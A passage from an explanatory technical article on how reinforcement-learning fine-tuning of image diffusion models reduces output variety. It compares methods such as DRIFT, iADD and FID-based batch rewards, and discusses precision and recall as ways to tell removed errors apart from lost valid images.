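DRIFT did best among the fine-tuned models on all three measures. It beat plain GRPO by about a quarter on DreamSim and by slightly more on CLIP. DRIFT used DreamSim in training but not CLIP, so it hadn't merely learned to score well on DreamSim. It still recovered only about a third of the DreamSim diversity that GRPO had lost, while the ordinary KL penalty recovered less than a tenth.

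CADS, an alternative that needs no training, weakens the prompt's influence during part of the denoising. It raised the original model's DreamSim diversity to 0.687 but slightly lowered its reward.

### iADD changes which steps learn

*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, October 2026) changes which denoising steps the program trains and which paths it follows, without rewarding variety. Training starts with only five of the 20 steps, concentrating on the early, noisy ones. Later stages train 10, 15 and finally all 20. During generation, the program regularly drops the paths that look least likely to earn a high reward and splits the most promising ones into several branches.

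Neupane and colleagues argue against training only the late steps, which some earlier methods did partly to protect variety, because early steps have more influence on the finished image. In their tests, training any five steps preserved more variety than training only late ones. They also measured how much the whole denoising process squeezes the space of starting noise into a smaller region of images. On a logarithmic scale where lower numbers mean more squeezing, training a few steps gave −25,963 and training all of them gave −27,568. The difference of 1,605 is 3.7 times its standard error.

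They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise CLIPScore and compared several methods on prompts about animals doing unusual things, such as a whale riding a bike. BranchGRPO is another group-based method.

| Method | CLIPScore | LPIPS distance between images for one prompt | Success on rare prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 0.389 | 0.762 | 61.7% |
| BranchGRPO | 0.385 | 0.745 | 56.7% |
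| iADD | 0.383 | 0.769 | 78.3% |
| iADD with GRPO | 0.413 | 0.778 | 88.3% |

iADD's images were only about 1% further apart than DanceGRPO's, a small gain in variety. Without a figure for the original model, it is unclear how much variety any of the methods lost.

The gain is much larger on rare prompts, meaning those for which the original model rarely reached a CLIPScore of 0.34. The success rate is the share of images that reach that score, so noise can't raise it unless CLIP wrongly gives noisy images high scores. The success rate doesn't measure variety, since 24 copies of one good picture would score 100%. The result also doesn't show that iADD would help the third kind in the example above, which is a rare kind of image for an ordinary prompt.

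### Scoring a whole batch

A reward that looks at one image at a time cannot tell that a kind of image is missing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, an ICML paper, therefore give the reward to a set of images. They use the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images. With a single feature it would be

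FID = ( μ_g − μ_r )² + ( σ_g − σ_r )²

where μ is the mean of the feature, σ is its standard deviation, and g and r stand for generated and real images. A generator that always produced the average image would match the mean perfectly, but its σ_g would be zero, so it would still pay a cost of σ_r². FID extends this to thousands of features and the correlations between them.

A reliable FID usually takes about 50,000 images, and a single score for that many images provides very little training signal for each one. Li, Xu and colleagues instead keep a set of 5,000 generated images and replace 50 of them with new images of the same classes. The negative FID of the changed set is the reward for those 50. They regenerate the full set every ten training steps to keep it close to the current generator's output.

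They tested this on SiT, which generates pictures for the class labels of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. FID improved from 8.30 to 5.77 in 450 steps. When they trained the same generator on ImageReward, one image at a time, FID worsened to 34.26 and the pictures became alike, with odd rainbow patterns. A model trained on FID naturally scores better on it, but the same kind of distance computed with DINOv2 features fell by a similar proportion, from 230 to 165, so the training had not simply exploited a weakness in FID's feature network.

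The method trains the generator with a random sampler, but the generator's FID barely improved with the deterministic sampler that people normally use. Li, Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second version, which uses the batch reward only to decide how to mix eight saved copies of a generator. FID fell only modestly, from 3.74 to 3.52 for one generator and from 2.57 to 2.52 for a larger one.

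The other limit is that a batch reward needs a collection of real images to match. ImageNet provides one for each class, but few text prompts come with hundreds of suitable photographs. A generator that matches the collection also copies its proportions, so if nearly all the doctors in the photographs are White, nearly all the generated doctors will be too.

### Removed errors or lost images?

Fine-tuning is meant to narrow a model's output somewhat. Before fine-tuning, some of the variety in a model's images comes from mistakes, such as hands with six fingers or three giraffes when the prompt asked for four. Removing these mistakes makes the output more uniform, but that shouldn't be counted as damage. A user who wants one good picture may not mind losing other kinds of variety either.

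Pairwise distance can't separate the two effects. Suppose 40% of the original model's images are errors, each 0.6 away from every other image, and the valid images have the shares and distances from the earlier example. D is then 0.54. Training that removes only the errors lowers D to 0.43, while training that also removes the second kind of valid image lowers it to 0.32. D falls in both cases, so a drop alone doesn't show whether the generator has lost anything of value.

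Measuring precision and recall separately can show whether training has removed errors or valid images. Precision is the share of generated images that are valid, and recall is the share of the valid range that the generator still covers. Removing errors raises precision and leaves recall unchanged, while removing valid images lowers recall.

Shekhawat and colleagues measured precision and recall in a toy problem with four equally good targets. GRPO had a precision of 0.997 but a recall of only 0.032, because it always went to the same target. Their own method, which divides each reward by the local density of similar samples, had a precision of 0.998 and a recall of 0.985. Average reward would have been a misleading measure, since GRPO scored 6.96 and their method 4.59 only because GRPO stayed close to the very top of one peak.

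Nobody knows the full range of valid images in advance, but a trainer can estimate it. People, or a judge that played no part in training, remove the invalid images from a sample of the original model's output and sort the rest into kinds, such as different compositions or styles. They then do the same for the trained model. The samples must be large enough to include the rarer kinds. A kind that makes up 10% of a model's output will be missing by chance from 8% of samples of 24 images, but from only 0.5% of samples of 50.

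Checking whether an image is valid is simpler when the prompt names a particular variation. If a user asks for a dark, low-contrast picture and gets a bright one, the generator has made a mistake. The DivGenBench results are therefore hard to dismiss as intended narrowing, because models fine-tuned with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO lost styles and tones that the prompts had requested. Their lower GenEval scores show that they also made more errors in the objects they drew.
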